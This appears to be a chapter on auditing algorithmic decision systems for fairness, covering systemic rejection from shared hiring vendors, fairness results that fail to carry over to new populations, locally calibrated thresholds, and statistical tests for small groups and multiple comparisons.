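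Some systemic rejection happens by chance. If four employers each reject 40% of applicants and decide independently, a person who applies to all four has a 0.4⁴ chance of rejection by all of them, or about 2.6%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 such people if the employers' decisions are linked:

| How the four employers decide | Rejected by each employer | Rejected by all four |
|---|---|---|
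| Independently | 400 | 26 |
| With models that partly agree | 400 | 66 |
| With one shared model and cut-off | 400 | 400 |

In the middle row, half the applicants have a 60% chance of rejection at each employer and the other half have a 20% chance.

An employer that audits its own hiring sees 400 rejections in every case, and its impact ratios could be 1 each time. It cannot detect systemic rejection because it does not know what happened to its applicants elsewhere. Pooling the employers' totals does not help, since every row has 1,600 rejections. A tester needs records that track each applicant across employers, and a shared vendor is one of the few organisations likely to have them.

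The pymetrics records did identify each applicant across employers. About 534,000 people, or 16% of the total, had applied to more than one position. Bommasani and colleagues compared how often these people were rejected everywhere they applied with the rate expected if the rejections were independent. For each person, they multiplied the rejection rates of the positions that person applied to. The product is the chance that randomly chosen applicants, a different one for each position, would all have been rejected. They then averaged these products over everyone who made the same number of applications to get the expected rate.

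Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% were rejected by all four. As a rough comparison, independent decisions would produce 3% at the average rejection rate of 41.8%, or 6% at a rejection rate of 50%. Among the 522 people who applied to ten positions, 4% (about 21 people) were rejected by all ten, whereas independent decisions would produce only 0.1% even at a 50% rejection rate. This group is small, but the observed rate was above the baseline for every number of applications, and chance cannot plausibly explain the difference.

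In a few cases, the cause was a shared model. Forty-two models served positions at more than one company, and an applicant to two companies with the same model would get the same score from both, but few people applied to such a pair. More often, different models used the same information. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, and pymetrics reused their results for any other position in that time. If two models both penalized caution, a cautious player would do badly with both. A person who played while ill or distracted would also have those results counted in every application during that period.

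Small differences between groups can also grow as people make more applications. The pooled rejection rates were 47.5% for Black applicants and 41.7% for White applicants. If four decisions at those rates were independent, 5.1% of Black applicants and 3.0% of White applicants would be rejected by all four. Black applicants would then be 1.7 times as likely as White applicants to face systemic rejection, even though the impact ratio for a single application is 0.90.

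### Whether the shared vendor is responsible

Even without a shared vendor, employers can reject the same people more often than they would if their decisions were independent. This happens when some people are better qualified than others and every employer notices. To study hiring without a single vendor, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies between October 2019 and April 2021.

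No fictitious applicant had sent the same résumé to several companies, so the researchers treated résumés as belonging to one person if they matched on 11 details, including first name, race, gender, whether the applicant was over 40, and membership of certain clubs. They counted how often all of a person's applications failed to get a callback. With four applications, this happened 28.9% of the time, compared with a baseline prediction of 33.3%. With ten, it happened 3.2% of the time, compared with 6.4%. The differences were no larger than chance would produce for any number of applications.

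Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be a feature of centralised algorithmic assessment. The comparison supports this less strongly than it seems to, because the economists designed their résumés to be about equally appealing to each employer, leaving few lasting differences in quality for employers to agree about. Real applicants do differ in quality, so human recruiters who never spoke to one another might also reject some of the same people repeatedly. The experiment could not detect this.

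The experiment also covered entry-level jobs in the United States, while the pymetrics positions were worldwide and went up to director level. Callbacks are harder to get than recommendations, and although the baseline adjusts for different success rates, it does not adjust for different kinds of applicant. A better comparison would follow real people who applied both to employers that shared a vendor and to employers that did not.

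Another weakness of the observed rates is that people who get a job usually stop applying, so those with four or ten applications probably include an unusually large share who had already been rejected. That would raise the rate of systemic rejection above the baseline even if every decision were independent.

### What happens when everyone applies more widely

A simulation avoids the problem of successful applicants dropping out. Because the models always give the same score for the same game results, the researchers could find out how people would have scored for other jobs. They chose 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run their game results through 495 models. Technical changes at the company left usable results for 939 of the applicants.

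Even the applicant with the fewest recommendations was recommended by 52 models, or about 11%. Rejection by every employer in real life therefore did not mean that an applicant would have been rejected everywhere.

Nobody applies for 495 kinds of job, so the researchers ran a more realistic test by giving each person a set of plausible alternatives. If someone had applied through model X, the researchers added any model Y that other applicants to X had also applied through. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. The researchers then drew models at random from each set and recorded how often all the drawn models rejected the applicant.

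On average, it took 25 models to bring the rate of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if their decisions had been independent. The models' decisions were therefore linked even when the number of applications did not depend on earlier results. A recommendation only gets a recruiter to consider an applicant, so getting a job would take even more applications.

The risk of rejection by every model varies widely around the average. The applicant recommended by only 52 of the 495 models would still have about a 6% chance of being rejected by all of 25 models drawn at random, and would need about 60 applications to bring that chance below 0.1%. Advice to apply more widely is therefore least useful to applicants whom few models recommend.

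### If the rejected applicants are unsuitable

The argument against calling systemic rejection unfair is that some people may lack what all of their chosen jobs require. If ten hospitals reject an applicant for a surgeon's job who has no medical training, their agreement suggests that their hiring works, and making their decisions more independent would only add mistakes. A shared vendor can also change who is selected without reducing the total number, so that some people are recommended everywhere and others nowhere.

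This defence depends on the models being accurate, which the study cannot establish because Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well any applicant would have done the job. They acknowledge that this limits their findings on systemic rejection, but not those on adverse impact, which requires no such measure. The simulation does not show that the models are accurate either. A recommendation from 52 models shows that a person's play resembled that of staff in some roles, which is weaker evidence than good performance at work.

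Even an accurate model makes mistakes, and when several employers share it, those mistakes fall on the same people. Suppose 1,000 suitable people each apply to four employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all four reject the same person is 1 in 10,000, so probably nobody is rejected everywhere. If all four use the same model and cut-off, they all reject the same 100 people. Each employer's true positive rate is 90% in both cases, but with the shared model, those 100 people lose the chance that another employer might correct the mistake.

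Accuracy for any one employer is therefore not enough to justify sharing a vendor. The case for sharing is strongest when a test measures something each job clearly requires and a person can soon take it again. It is weaker for a set of games whose link to the work is uncertain and whose results last 330 days. Long unemployment can damage a person's health and finances and make later employers less willing to interview them, so repeatedly rejecting one person can do more harm than the same number of rejections spread across different people.

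Employers could test how much of the models' agreement reflects real suitability by letting a random sample of applicants through the first stage and seeing how they do, as Bana recommended to Smith. With the vendor's help, they could then compare people whom one model had rejected with people whom many models had rejected. If the second group did much worse at work, the agreement would reflect real suitability, but if both groups did equally well, it would reflect a shared error. A cheaper check would be to have some applicants play the games again after a few weeks. A large change in their scores would mean that many rejections depended on how applicants happened to play that day.

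## Whether a passing result holds in a new population

A system that passes every fairness test at one bank or hospital can fail at another, even if nobody changes the software. A difference in base rates is enough to cause this.

### The same model with different base rates

Suppose a lender's model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default, in both groups. Its true positive rate is 0.8 and its false positive rate is 0.2, so it satisfies equalised odds. In the first town, half of each group would repay. In the second town, half of group A would repay, but only 20% of group B. The selection rate follows from the base rate:

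selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

| Per 1,000 applicants | First town, either group | Second town, group A | Second town, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 500 | 200 |
| Repayers approved | 400 | 400 | 160 |
| Defaulters approved | 100 | 100 | 160 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Impact ratio | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Predictive value | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

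In the second town the model fails the four-fifths rule, and half of the group B borrowers it approves will default. A tester who measured only equalised odds would see no change. With these error rates, the model fails the rule whenever fewer than a third of group B would repay, because at one third group B's selection rate is 0.4, exactly 80% of group A's.

### Kinds of distribution shift

The example assumes that the model's error rates stay the same in the second town, but they often change. A distribution shift is a difference between the population a system was built or tested on and the one it now serves. How a shift affects a fairness measure depends on what differs between the two populations. The table uses lending terms, and authors define some of the names in it more broadly.

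| What differs | What stays the same | Measures that carry over | Measures it can disturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's share of applicants (demographic shift) | The people within each group | Impact ratio, equalised odds, predictive parity, calibration | Overall accuracy and overall selection rate |
| Base rates (label shift) | In each group, repayers have the same mix of details as before, and so do defaulters | Equalised odds | Impact ratio, predictive parity, calibration |
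| Applicants' details (covariate shift) | People in the same group with the same details are equally likely to repay | Calibration, if the score was right for every combination of details | Impact ratio, equalised odds, predictive parity |
| The link between details and outcomes (concept shift) | The mix of details within each group | Impact ratio | Equalised odds, predictive parity, calibration |

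As an example of covariate shift, suppose the invented bank, using its strict cut-off, opens a branch where group A is the same, but of 1,000 group B applicants, 300 score 0.9, 100 score 0.5 and 600 score 0.1. The scores are still calibrated, so 380 of the group B applicants would repay, and the bank approves 270 of those 380. Group B's true positive rate rises from 54% to 71%, above group A's 67.5%, but the impact ratio is still 0.67.

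Cook County's property boom was closer to a concept shift, since the valuations stayed fixed while the prices they were supposed to match changed. A recession can cause the same kind of shift in lending, because the same applicants become less likely to repay.

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, give the general conditions. The gap in selection rates carries over if

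Pr(details | group, old place) = Pr(details | group, new place)

and the gap in equalised odds carries over if

Pr(details | group, outcome, old place) = Pr(details | group, outcome, new place)

Real shifts often break both conditions at once. For example, a new medical device may produce different images and reach patients who are healthier or sicker than before. Schrouff and colleagues call this a compound shift. A fairness measure may still stay the same under such a shift, but it isn't guaranteed to.

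### One model in fifty states

For years, researchers could rarely see how much location matters because so many of them used the same data. More than 300 papers on fairness used UCI Adult, which contains 48,842 records from a 1994 US survey and is used to predict who earns over $50,000. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) built a replacement from census surveys covering every state in each year from 2014 to 2018.

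One study trained an income model in one state and tested it in the other 49. Accuracy and the gap in selection rates between racial groups varied widely, and either could rise or fall. Adjusting the cut-offs to equalise selection rates in the original state could still leave them unequal elsewhere. The adjustment also reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and nearly 5% in others.

The fairness results were steadier over time. A national model trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate by 2018, but its gap in selection rates barely changed. However, the economy grew throughout those five years, and Cook County's experience shows that a boom in particular neighbourhoods can change fairness quickly.

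A developer also has to decide where to apply a correction. Ding and colleagues compared one national model, with one set of cut-offs for each group, with a separate model and cut-offs for each state:

| | Accuracy | Gap between White and Black selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| National model, no correction | 81.7% | 17.7 points |
| National model, national correction | 79.2% | 0.3 points |
| State models, state corrections | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

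The state corrections were more accurate and almost closed the national gap. The national correction looks just as fair in this table, but the figures are pooled across states, so there could be large gaps within states that they don't show.

Whether a result holds depends on the prediction task as well as the place. In 1994, $50,000 was a high income, above what 88% of Black people and 89% of women earned. When Ding and colleagues lowered the income threshold to about $25,000, equalising selection rates reduced accuracy much more. A study that used only the usual $50,000 threshold would have made this loss look small.

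### Medical models at a second site

Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on 12,024 skin cases from 17 US clinics. It sorted photographs into 26 common conditions and an "other" category, and they counted the model as correct if the right answer was among its top three. Its accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points on new US cases, but by up to 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

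To find out what had changed, they compared the two sets of cases in stages:

1. Compare the patients' ages and sexes.
2. Weight the cases so that ages and sexes match, then compare how common each condition is.
3. Weight the cases so that the conditions match too, then compare the images.

The weighting matters because older patients have different skin conditions from younger ones. Without it, a tester could mistake a difference in age for a difference in disease.

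All three comparisons showed a difference. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 against 40. Three conditions still differed in frequency after weighting. The images also differed. Among women over 65 with one common type of growth, a typical US case had three photographs and a typical Colombian case had five, although only 18 such cases came from Colombia. The data met neither requirement for fairness to carry over. These comparisons can miss a shift when there are few cases, so finding no difference does not show that a new site is safe.

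The new population may be in the same hospital. In a second experiment, Schrouff and colleagues used records from one Boston hospital to predict which intensive-care patients would stay more than three days. They trained the model on 17,641 patients in general units and tested it on 10,442 in cardiac units. Patients aged 45 to 64 got worse predictions than other ages in the general units and better ones in the cardiac units, even though the largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both.

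In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on images from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Disease rates varied widely. For example, fluid around the lungs appeared in 20.0% of the images from Boston, 38.6% of those from California and 5.9% of those from Spain.

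Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere too, but the same was not true of fairness. In five of 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a characteristic such as age or race, models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, smaller gaps in Boston were only weakly associated with smaller gaps elsewhere. A hospital that checked only accuracy at a new site could easily miss a wider fairness gap.

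In the preprint of this study, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, analysed one failure with a formula that works for any error rate:

new gap = old gap + change in group 1's rate − change in group 2's rate

The model decided whether an X-ray was free of disease, so a false positive meant telling a sick patient that they were healthy. In the Californian data, on which the researchers had trained the model, the false positive rates for women and men differed by 0.1 points. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points. Since the model got worse mostly for women, the remedy would be to find out what made the Boston images of women harder to read. Correcting the model in California could not have helped, because it had almost no gap there.

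Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to choose a model before seeing any data from the new site. They measured how well a second model could predict a patient's group from the first model's internal representation of the image. Across 42 combinations of site, diagnosis and characteristic, choosing the model whose representation was least predictive of group led to smaller gaps on average than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original site. This is a reasonable way to choose between otherwise similar models, but an average cannot show whether a particular model will be fair in a particular hospital.

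These medical models are from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of the gaps may not apply to current products. But the gaps come mostly from differences between patients, diseases and equipment, which a newer model does not remove.

### Corrections that work in one place and fail in another

A developer who finds a gap in the original population will probably correct it, but the correction may not carry over to a new population either. Schrouff and colleagues adjusted their intensive-care model to equalise error rates between age groups. The accuracy gap fell from 7 points to 0.8 in the general units but rose to 11.4 in the cardiac units, where the gap in equalised odds also rose from 0.05 to 0.16. This is probably because the correction helped the age groups for which the model had performed badly in the general units, and it was already performing well for some of those groups in the cardiac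 units.

In the study that tested the cumulative-sum monitor, Narla also tested whether one type of correction works for many kinds of decision. Narla set a separate cut-off for each group to equalise selection rates, and compared the gap before and after in the same 21 combinations of a model and a data set. These covered reoffending, income, law school, loans, health care and school grades.

| Gap before the correction | Combinations | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
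|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.2 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 0.05 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The table seems to support correcting large gaps and leaving small ones alone, but the evidence for both recommendations is weaker than it looks.

Most of the failures with large gaps came from how Narla measured the gap, which is the difference between the highest and lowest selection rates of any group, however small. The test data for COMPAS included seven Asian defendants and one Native American, so changing a few decisions could determine the result for the whole system. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the correction narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 combinations. In the remaining one, a model of students' grades, Narla had chosen the cut-offs using the same records that trained the model. Choosing them on separate records reduced the gap from 0.235 to 0.007, whereas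 the original method had increased it to 0.363. The study also counted one set of law school records twice. Without the duplicate, the original 9 of 14 becomes 6 of 11 or 7 of 12.

The evidence of harm is even weaker. Two of the three small gaps that widened were between types of business applying for farm loans, not between groups of people. The third went from 0.018 to 0.019. A gap that starts near zero can also grow much more than it can shrink, so even random changes would produce this pattern.

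The drop in approvals in the consumer loan data is a better reason for caution. Before the correction, one model predicted default for borrowers in the lowest income quarter 2.8 times as often as for those in the highest. Afterwards, the rates were almost equal, but they had risen from below 4% to about 40% in every income quarter, although only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted. Part of this increase came from a change Narla made at the same time to what the cut-offs were meant to optimise. A lender that looked only at the ratio would think the correction had worked, even though it was turning away many more people at every income level.

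### Why a fixed threshold can mislead

A system's results may change between places, and the result that should count as suspicious may change too. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) shows this for decisions that involve geography, such as loans and insurance.

The measure compares pairs of people with similar qualifications who live in different areas. A pair counts against the system if the person from the area with the higher share of protected-group residents gets the worse outcome, and it counts for more if the difference in share is larger. Even a fair system will not score zero. Suppose two equally qualified people each have a 30% chance of refusal. The chance that the person from the higher-share area is refused and the other is approved is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the shares differ by 0.2, the expected score is 0.21 × 0.2 =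 0.042. In a more segregated city, where they differ by 0.3, it is 0.063. A regulator that flagged every score above 0.05 would flag the system in the second city, although it is fair in both.

Harmless differences between areas add to the problem. Refusals may cluster where a local industry is in decline, and by chance the protected group may live mostly in those areas in one city and mostly elsewhere in another. Jafta and colleagues therefore propose a six-step protocol that sets a new threshold for every audit:

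1. Declare which qualifications make two people comparable, and remove the part of those qualifications that location explains.
2. Declare how much outcomes may vary between areas in a fair system.
3. Map where the protected group lives and how qualifications vary by area, without looking at the outcomes.
4. Calculate the disparity between comparable people, together with its uncertainty.
5. Use the declared fair system to simulate many sets of outcomes for this city, and flag the real system if its disparity is in roughly the top 5%.
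6. Report the verdict, the threshold, the uncertainty and the declarations.

The regulator makes the first two decisions, with advice from experts and the people affected, before anyone sees the outcomes. Otherwise an auditor could adjust those decisions until the system passed.

Jafta and colleagues tested the protocol on simulated cities of 800 people, where they knew which systems were fair. They set a threshold that 5% of fair cities would exceed if outcomes had no harmless clustering, then applied it to cities with such clustering. They ran one version of the audit with perfect knowledge of where groups lived and how qualified people were, and another in which they estimated both, as a real auditor would have to.

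| | Borrowed threshold | Local threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *Perfect knowledge* | | |
| Fair systems wrongly flagged | 21.0% | 6.2% |
| Unfair systems detected | 68.4% | 43.8% |
| *Realistic audit* | | |
| Fair systems wrongly flagged | 9.2% | 3.4% |
| Unfair systems detected | 27.4% | 22.4% |

The study's summary gives the worst false-flag rate, 21.0%, alongside the small loss of detection in the realistic audit, but the two figures come from different versions of the audit. With perfect knowledge, local calibration removed more false flags but also lost over a third of the detections. The realistic audit lost much less, but it had few detections to lose because it missed nearly four in five unfair systems. A pass is therefore weak evidence of fairness, as Jafta and colleagues acknowledge.

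Two of the simulated cities show how a borrowed threshold can get both answers wrong:

| | City A (fair) | City B (unfair) |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity score | 0.0468 | 0.0405 |
| Borrowed threshold | 0.0441 | 0.0441 |
| Local threshold | 0.0508 | 0.0396 |
| Verdict with borrowed threshold | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Verdict with local threshold | Not flagged | Flagged |

Larger samples did not solve the problem. Even with 1,600 residents per city, the borrowed threshold flagged 17.8% of fair cities in the version with perfect knowledge, because more data from one city does not make that city resemble another.

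The protocol's biggest weakness is its dependence on the second step, in which auditors represent the permitted variation with a grid laid over the city. A finer grid permits more local differences. With perfect knowledge, moving from a 3 × 3 grid to a 5 × 5 grid cut detection from 46.6% to 14.6%, while false flags fell only from 4.4% to 3.2%, because auditors using the finer grid counted much of the real unfairness as ordinary variation between neighbourhoods. Jafta and colleagues want auditors to report the verdict under coarser and finer grids too, which would at least show when the choice of grid decides the result.

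Regulators cannot use a grid to decide whether a difference between neighbourhoods is legitimate. A weak local job market may be a consequence of redlining, and a regulator who accepts it as a legitimate difference builds the effects of redlining into the definition of a fair system. A fixed limit on the impact ratio, such as 0.8, avoids this argument and is easier for a company to plan around. But it also rests on an unstated assumption about the population, since the same error rates gave an impact ratio of 1 in one of the two towns and 0.64 in the other. I expect most regulators would keep a fixed limit as a trigger for investigation and use a local comparison to interpret the result.

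### Guarantees and their assumptions

Some researchers try to build models whose fairness will hold in places they have not yet tested. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, consider what happens when the mix of groups changes. If a model selects a share r₀ of one group and r₁ of another, and the second group makes up a share π of the population, then:

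overall selection rate = r₀ + π(r₁ − r₀)

Suppose the model selects 80% of the first group and 40% of the second. As the second group grows from none of the population to all of it, the overall selection rate falls in a straight line from 80% to 40%, and the slope of that line is the fairness gap. The overall rate stays constant only if the two groups' selection rates, r₀ and r₁, are equal, which is demographic parity.

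Their method trains 30 or so models on versions of the data with different group mixes, then blends them so that the overall rate stays close to a chosen target for a wide range of mixes. It does not need to know the mix in the new place. The guarantee is statistical, so it allows for some error and a small chance of failure, and it rests on an assumption about what else may change:

- For equal selection rates, the people within each group must be the same as before, in both their details and their outcomes. Only the groups' shares may change.
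- For equal true positive rates, people with the same outcome in the same group must have the same mix of details as before. The overall base rate must also stay the same, but the base rates of the groups may change.

The guarantee for selection rates therefore does not cover the second town, where group B's own base rate fell. It assumes that nothing within the groups has changed, and in that case an ordinary model with equal selection rates would also keep them equal. The method adds control over the overall selection rate, which matters to a lender that wants to approve about the same share of applicants everywhere.

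Taturyan and colleagues trained models on Californian census records and tested them in 11 other states. Their own model stayed closest to the target rate in every state, but its rate still varied with the state's racial mix. They attribute this variation to states differing in more than the size of each group.

Earlier methods relied on other assumptions. One, by Singh and colleagues, keeps only the input features that satisfy the conditions for fairness to carry over. Schrouff and colleagues point out that it cannot handle label shift and would have left the model in their intensive-care example with no features. Other methods adjust the model to each new site. Several of these first need labelled cases from the site and produce a separate model for each one, so the developer still has to collect local data.

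A guarantee is therefore most useful when a developer has good reason to think that only the group mix will change, such as when a lender advertises more widely in the same town. A tester can check part of this assumption by comparing each group's details in the old and new populations. If the details differ, the guarantee for selection rates does not apply.

### Choosing which contexts to test

No tester can examine every place, job and year in which a system might be used. A vendor like pymetrics may have well over a thousand positions. Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting data early from the places where developers expect to use a system and suspect a shift. The procedure below builds on that advice and uses the arithmetic above to choose where to test first.

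1. **List the planned contexts.** Record all seven parts of each deployment context, from the population to the workflow. Medicine has some field-specific additions. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a reporting guideline for bone and joint research, also asks about scanners, implants and whether a hospital is a teaching or community one. Equipment can matter a great deal. *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection, Characterization, and Management of Renal Masses*, a review of software for kidney tumours, describes a model that did worse on scanners from other manufacturers.

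2. **Collect the cheap facts.** Group shares, applicants' details and estimated base rates are often available before launch. The tester can also run the model on local cases without acting on the output, which gives selection rates immediately.

3. **Predict the result.** Assume that the error rates carry over, and use the formula for selection rates to estimate the impact ratio in each context. For the model with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2:

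| Town | Base rate, group A | Base rate, group B | Predicted impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| North | 50% | 40% | 0.88 |
| East | 60% | 30% | 0.68 |
| South | 30% | 20% | 0.84 |
| West | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

4. **Test the likely failures first.** East comes first because the model will probably fail the four-fifths rule there even if it works exactly as it did at home. West should come next, since nobody can predict its result. The tester should also move a town up the list if a wrong decision does more harm there, or if it has many people from a group that was rare in the original test.

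5. **Test where the prediction is least reliable.** If South uses a different credit bureau, its records may mean something different, and the error rates may change. The ratio of 0.84 would then be little more than a guess. Places with different equipment, different ways of recording outcomes or a recent economic shock belong in this step too.

6. **Add some contexts at random.** The likely failures give a poor picture of the contexts nobody tested, while a random sample can support an estimate. The estimate will be rough: if a quarter of all contexts had a disparity, ten chosen at random would still all be free of one about 6% of the time.

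7. **Compare each result with its prediction.** If North has an impact ratio of 0.70 instead of 0.88, something other than the base rates has changed. The tester should find out what it is, using the staged comparison from the skin study, and then test other towns that share it.

A tester who finds no problem in North still has no result for South. Until someone tests the system in South, the vendor should describe it as untested there, even if it has passed everywhere else.

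## How much evidence each test needs

Testing each job, stage and town separately leaves few people in each comparison. The Barcelona hiring audit had 285 entries from non-binary candidates, or about 14 for each of its 20 sectors. If the agency had shortlisted them at the same rate as men, a sector with 14 such entries would still have had none of them shortlisted about one time in six.

Larger data sets have the same problem. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a sample of 5,000 hospital admissions for diabetes. The sample contained 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only six of those were Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of race, sex and age band, eight had fewer than ten patients.

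### Testing a single gap

The two-proportion z-test checks whether chance could explain a gap between two selection rates. Let s_A and s_B be the rates, n_A and n_B the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate for both groups together:

z = (s_A − s_B) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

The denominator of z is the standard error, roughly the size of gap that chance would typically produce. If the groups had the same underlying rate, z would fall outside the range −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time, so testers usually call a gap statistically significant when its z is outside that range. Bommasani and colleagues used this test on the pymetrics data.

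Suppose a system selects 50% of group A and 39% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.78:

| | 100 people per group | 400 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 7.0 points | 3.5 points |
| z | 1.57 | 3.13 |
| Statistically significant | No | Yes |
| 95% range for the impact ratio | 0.57 to 1.07 | 0.67 to 0.91 |
| Chance of detecting a real gap of this size | 35% | 88% |

The ratio is below 0.8 in both columns, but with 100 people per group, chance could explain the difference in rates. With 400 per group, chance is an unlikely explanation. The true ratio could still be as high as 0.91, however, so the test shows that the rates differ but not that the true ratio is below 0.8.

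With 100 people per group, the test would miss a real gap of this size about two times in three, so a non-significant result in a small group is not evidence of fairness. An 80% chance of detecting the gap requires about 320 people per group. With 30 per group, and half of group A selected, the result is significant only if the system selects seven or fewer people from group B, an impact ratio of 0.47 or less.

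In very large samples, by contrast, even a small difference can be statistically significant. With 10,000 people per group, rates of 50% and 48% give a z of 2.83, although the impact ratio is 0.96. This is why studies of adverse impact usually require both a ratio below 0.8 and statistical significance.

To support a claim of fairness, a tester should decide in advance how large a gap would be acceptable, then check that the whole 95% range stays within that limit. Herlihy and colleagues could not do this for one measure, the share of patients who returned to hospital but whom the model had not referred for extra care. They detected no variation between groups, but the ranges were so wide that they concluded the sample was too small and did not claim that the model worked equally well for everyone.

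### When a group is too small for any result

The z-test relies on an approximation that is unreliable in small samples. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar large-sample test only if there are at least 30 people in each of four categories: selected and rejected, inside and outside the group. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian test, which treats every split between the four categories as equally likely at first, then updates those probabilities with the actual counts. The test then simulates many pairs of selection rates from the updated probabilities. If the middle 95% of the gaps between the paired rates excludes zero, the test reports a disparity.

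Some groups are too small for any outcome to count as evidence. If a system rejects half of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least nine rejections before the test can report a disadvantage. If the system rejects 90% of applicants, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, because a fair system with that rejection rate would reject all 35 about 2.5% of the time.

A fixed limit ignores the size of each group. Ferrara and colleagues split the COMPAS records into training and test data in 20 random ways. For one small group, a fixed limit of 10 percentage points indicated unfairness in about half of the splits, while their test gave the same result in all 20. In a set of income records, the fixed limit missed a smaller but statistically significant gap for a large group.

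*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues that Bayesian estimates may be more accurate but do not allow the same statistical and ethical evaluation as confidence intervals. With data on only ten people, the starting assumption can also affect the result, so an auditor should publish that assumption and show the result under a different one.

### Correcting for many tests

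Suppose a vendor runs 200 tests on systems that are all fair. At the 5% level, about ten will look unfair by chance.

To correct for this, the tester needs a p-value for each test, which is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the groups had the same underlying rate. In the example above, it is about 0.12 with 100 people per group and 0.002 with 400. The strictest common correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With 200 tests, the limit is 0.00025, so even the gap found with 400 people per group would no longer be statistically significant.

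The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits the share of flags that are false, instead of trying to prevent every false flag:

1. Calculate the p-value for each test.
2. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Give each rank its own limit, which is its rank divided by the number of tests, times 0.05.
4. Find the highest rank whose p-value is within its limit.
5. Flag that test and every test with a smaller p-value.

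Here are the results for ten jobs:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within its limit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7 to 10 | 0.12 or more | 0.035 to 0.050 | No | No |

The fourth job's p-value is above its limit, but the procedure flags the job because the fifth job's p-value is within its limit. Without a correction, the tester would have flagged six jobs, and with the Bonferroni correction, only two. In the pymetrics study, the Benjamini-Hochberg correction reduced the number of positions flagged for adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82.

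The limits depend on the number of tests, so a vendor could hide a problem by adding jobs that pass easily. If it added 190, the limit for the first rank would fall to 0.00025 and the procedure would flag none of the ten jobs above. The auditor should settle the list of tests before anyone sees the results.

### Certifying that groups are treated well

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to flag groups that a system probably treats badly. They use a stricter method to certify groups that it probably treats well, because they consider a false certificate more harmful than a false flag. The method gives every group a bound on its gap, and all the bounds hold at once with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. It uses the bootstrap, which imitates the effect of chance by resampling the data:

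1. Calculate the gap for each group.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the records, allowing the same record to appear more than once, and recalculate every gap.
3. Find the largest change in any group's gap, after adjusting for group size.
4. Repeat this several hundred times, and find the value that the largest change exceeds in only 5% of samples.
5. Use that value to set each group's margin of error, with wider margins for smaller groups.

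If the largest plausible gap for a group is 4 points and the tester tolerates 5, the tester can certify that group. Step 3 always takes the worst error among all the groups, so the tester can check any number of them without further correction.

Cherian and Candès applied both methods to 6,781 COMPAS records. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above the average, including nearly every group of defendants under 25. The racial gap that ProPublica reported was concentrated among younger Black defendants. Predictive value, Northpointe's preferred measure, was no lower for Black defendants than for white ones, but they flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25 for low predictive values.

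Certification requires a lot of data. In one simulation, 100 cases were enough to certify only 15% of the groups that deserved it, and 1,600 cases were enough for 71%. The guarantee also holds only approximately in small samples. With 100 cases, bounds that should all have been correct at once 90% of the time were all correct 84% of the time.

### Partial pooling

A tester with little data on one job can borrow from others. Separate estimates for each job vary a lot by chance, while a single pooled estimate hides real differences between jobs. Partial pooling is a compromise:

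estimate = average gap + w × (the job's own gap − average gap)

w = V ÷ (V + the job's standard error squared)

V is the variance of the true gaps between jobs, which the tester estimates from all the jobs together. Suppose the average gap is 4 points and the true gaps have a standard deviation of 5 points, so V is 25. A job with an 11-point gap and 100 people per group has a standard error of 7, so w is 0.34 and the estimate is 6.4 points. With 400 people per group, w is 0.67 and the estimate is 8.7 points, because the average gap has less influence on the estimate when a job has more data.

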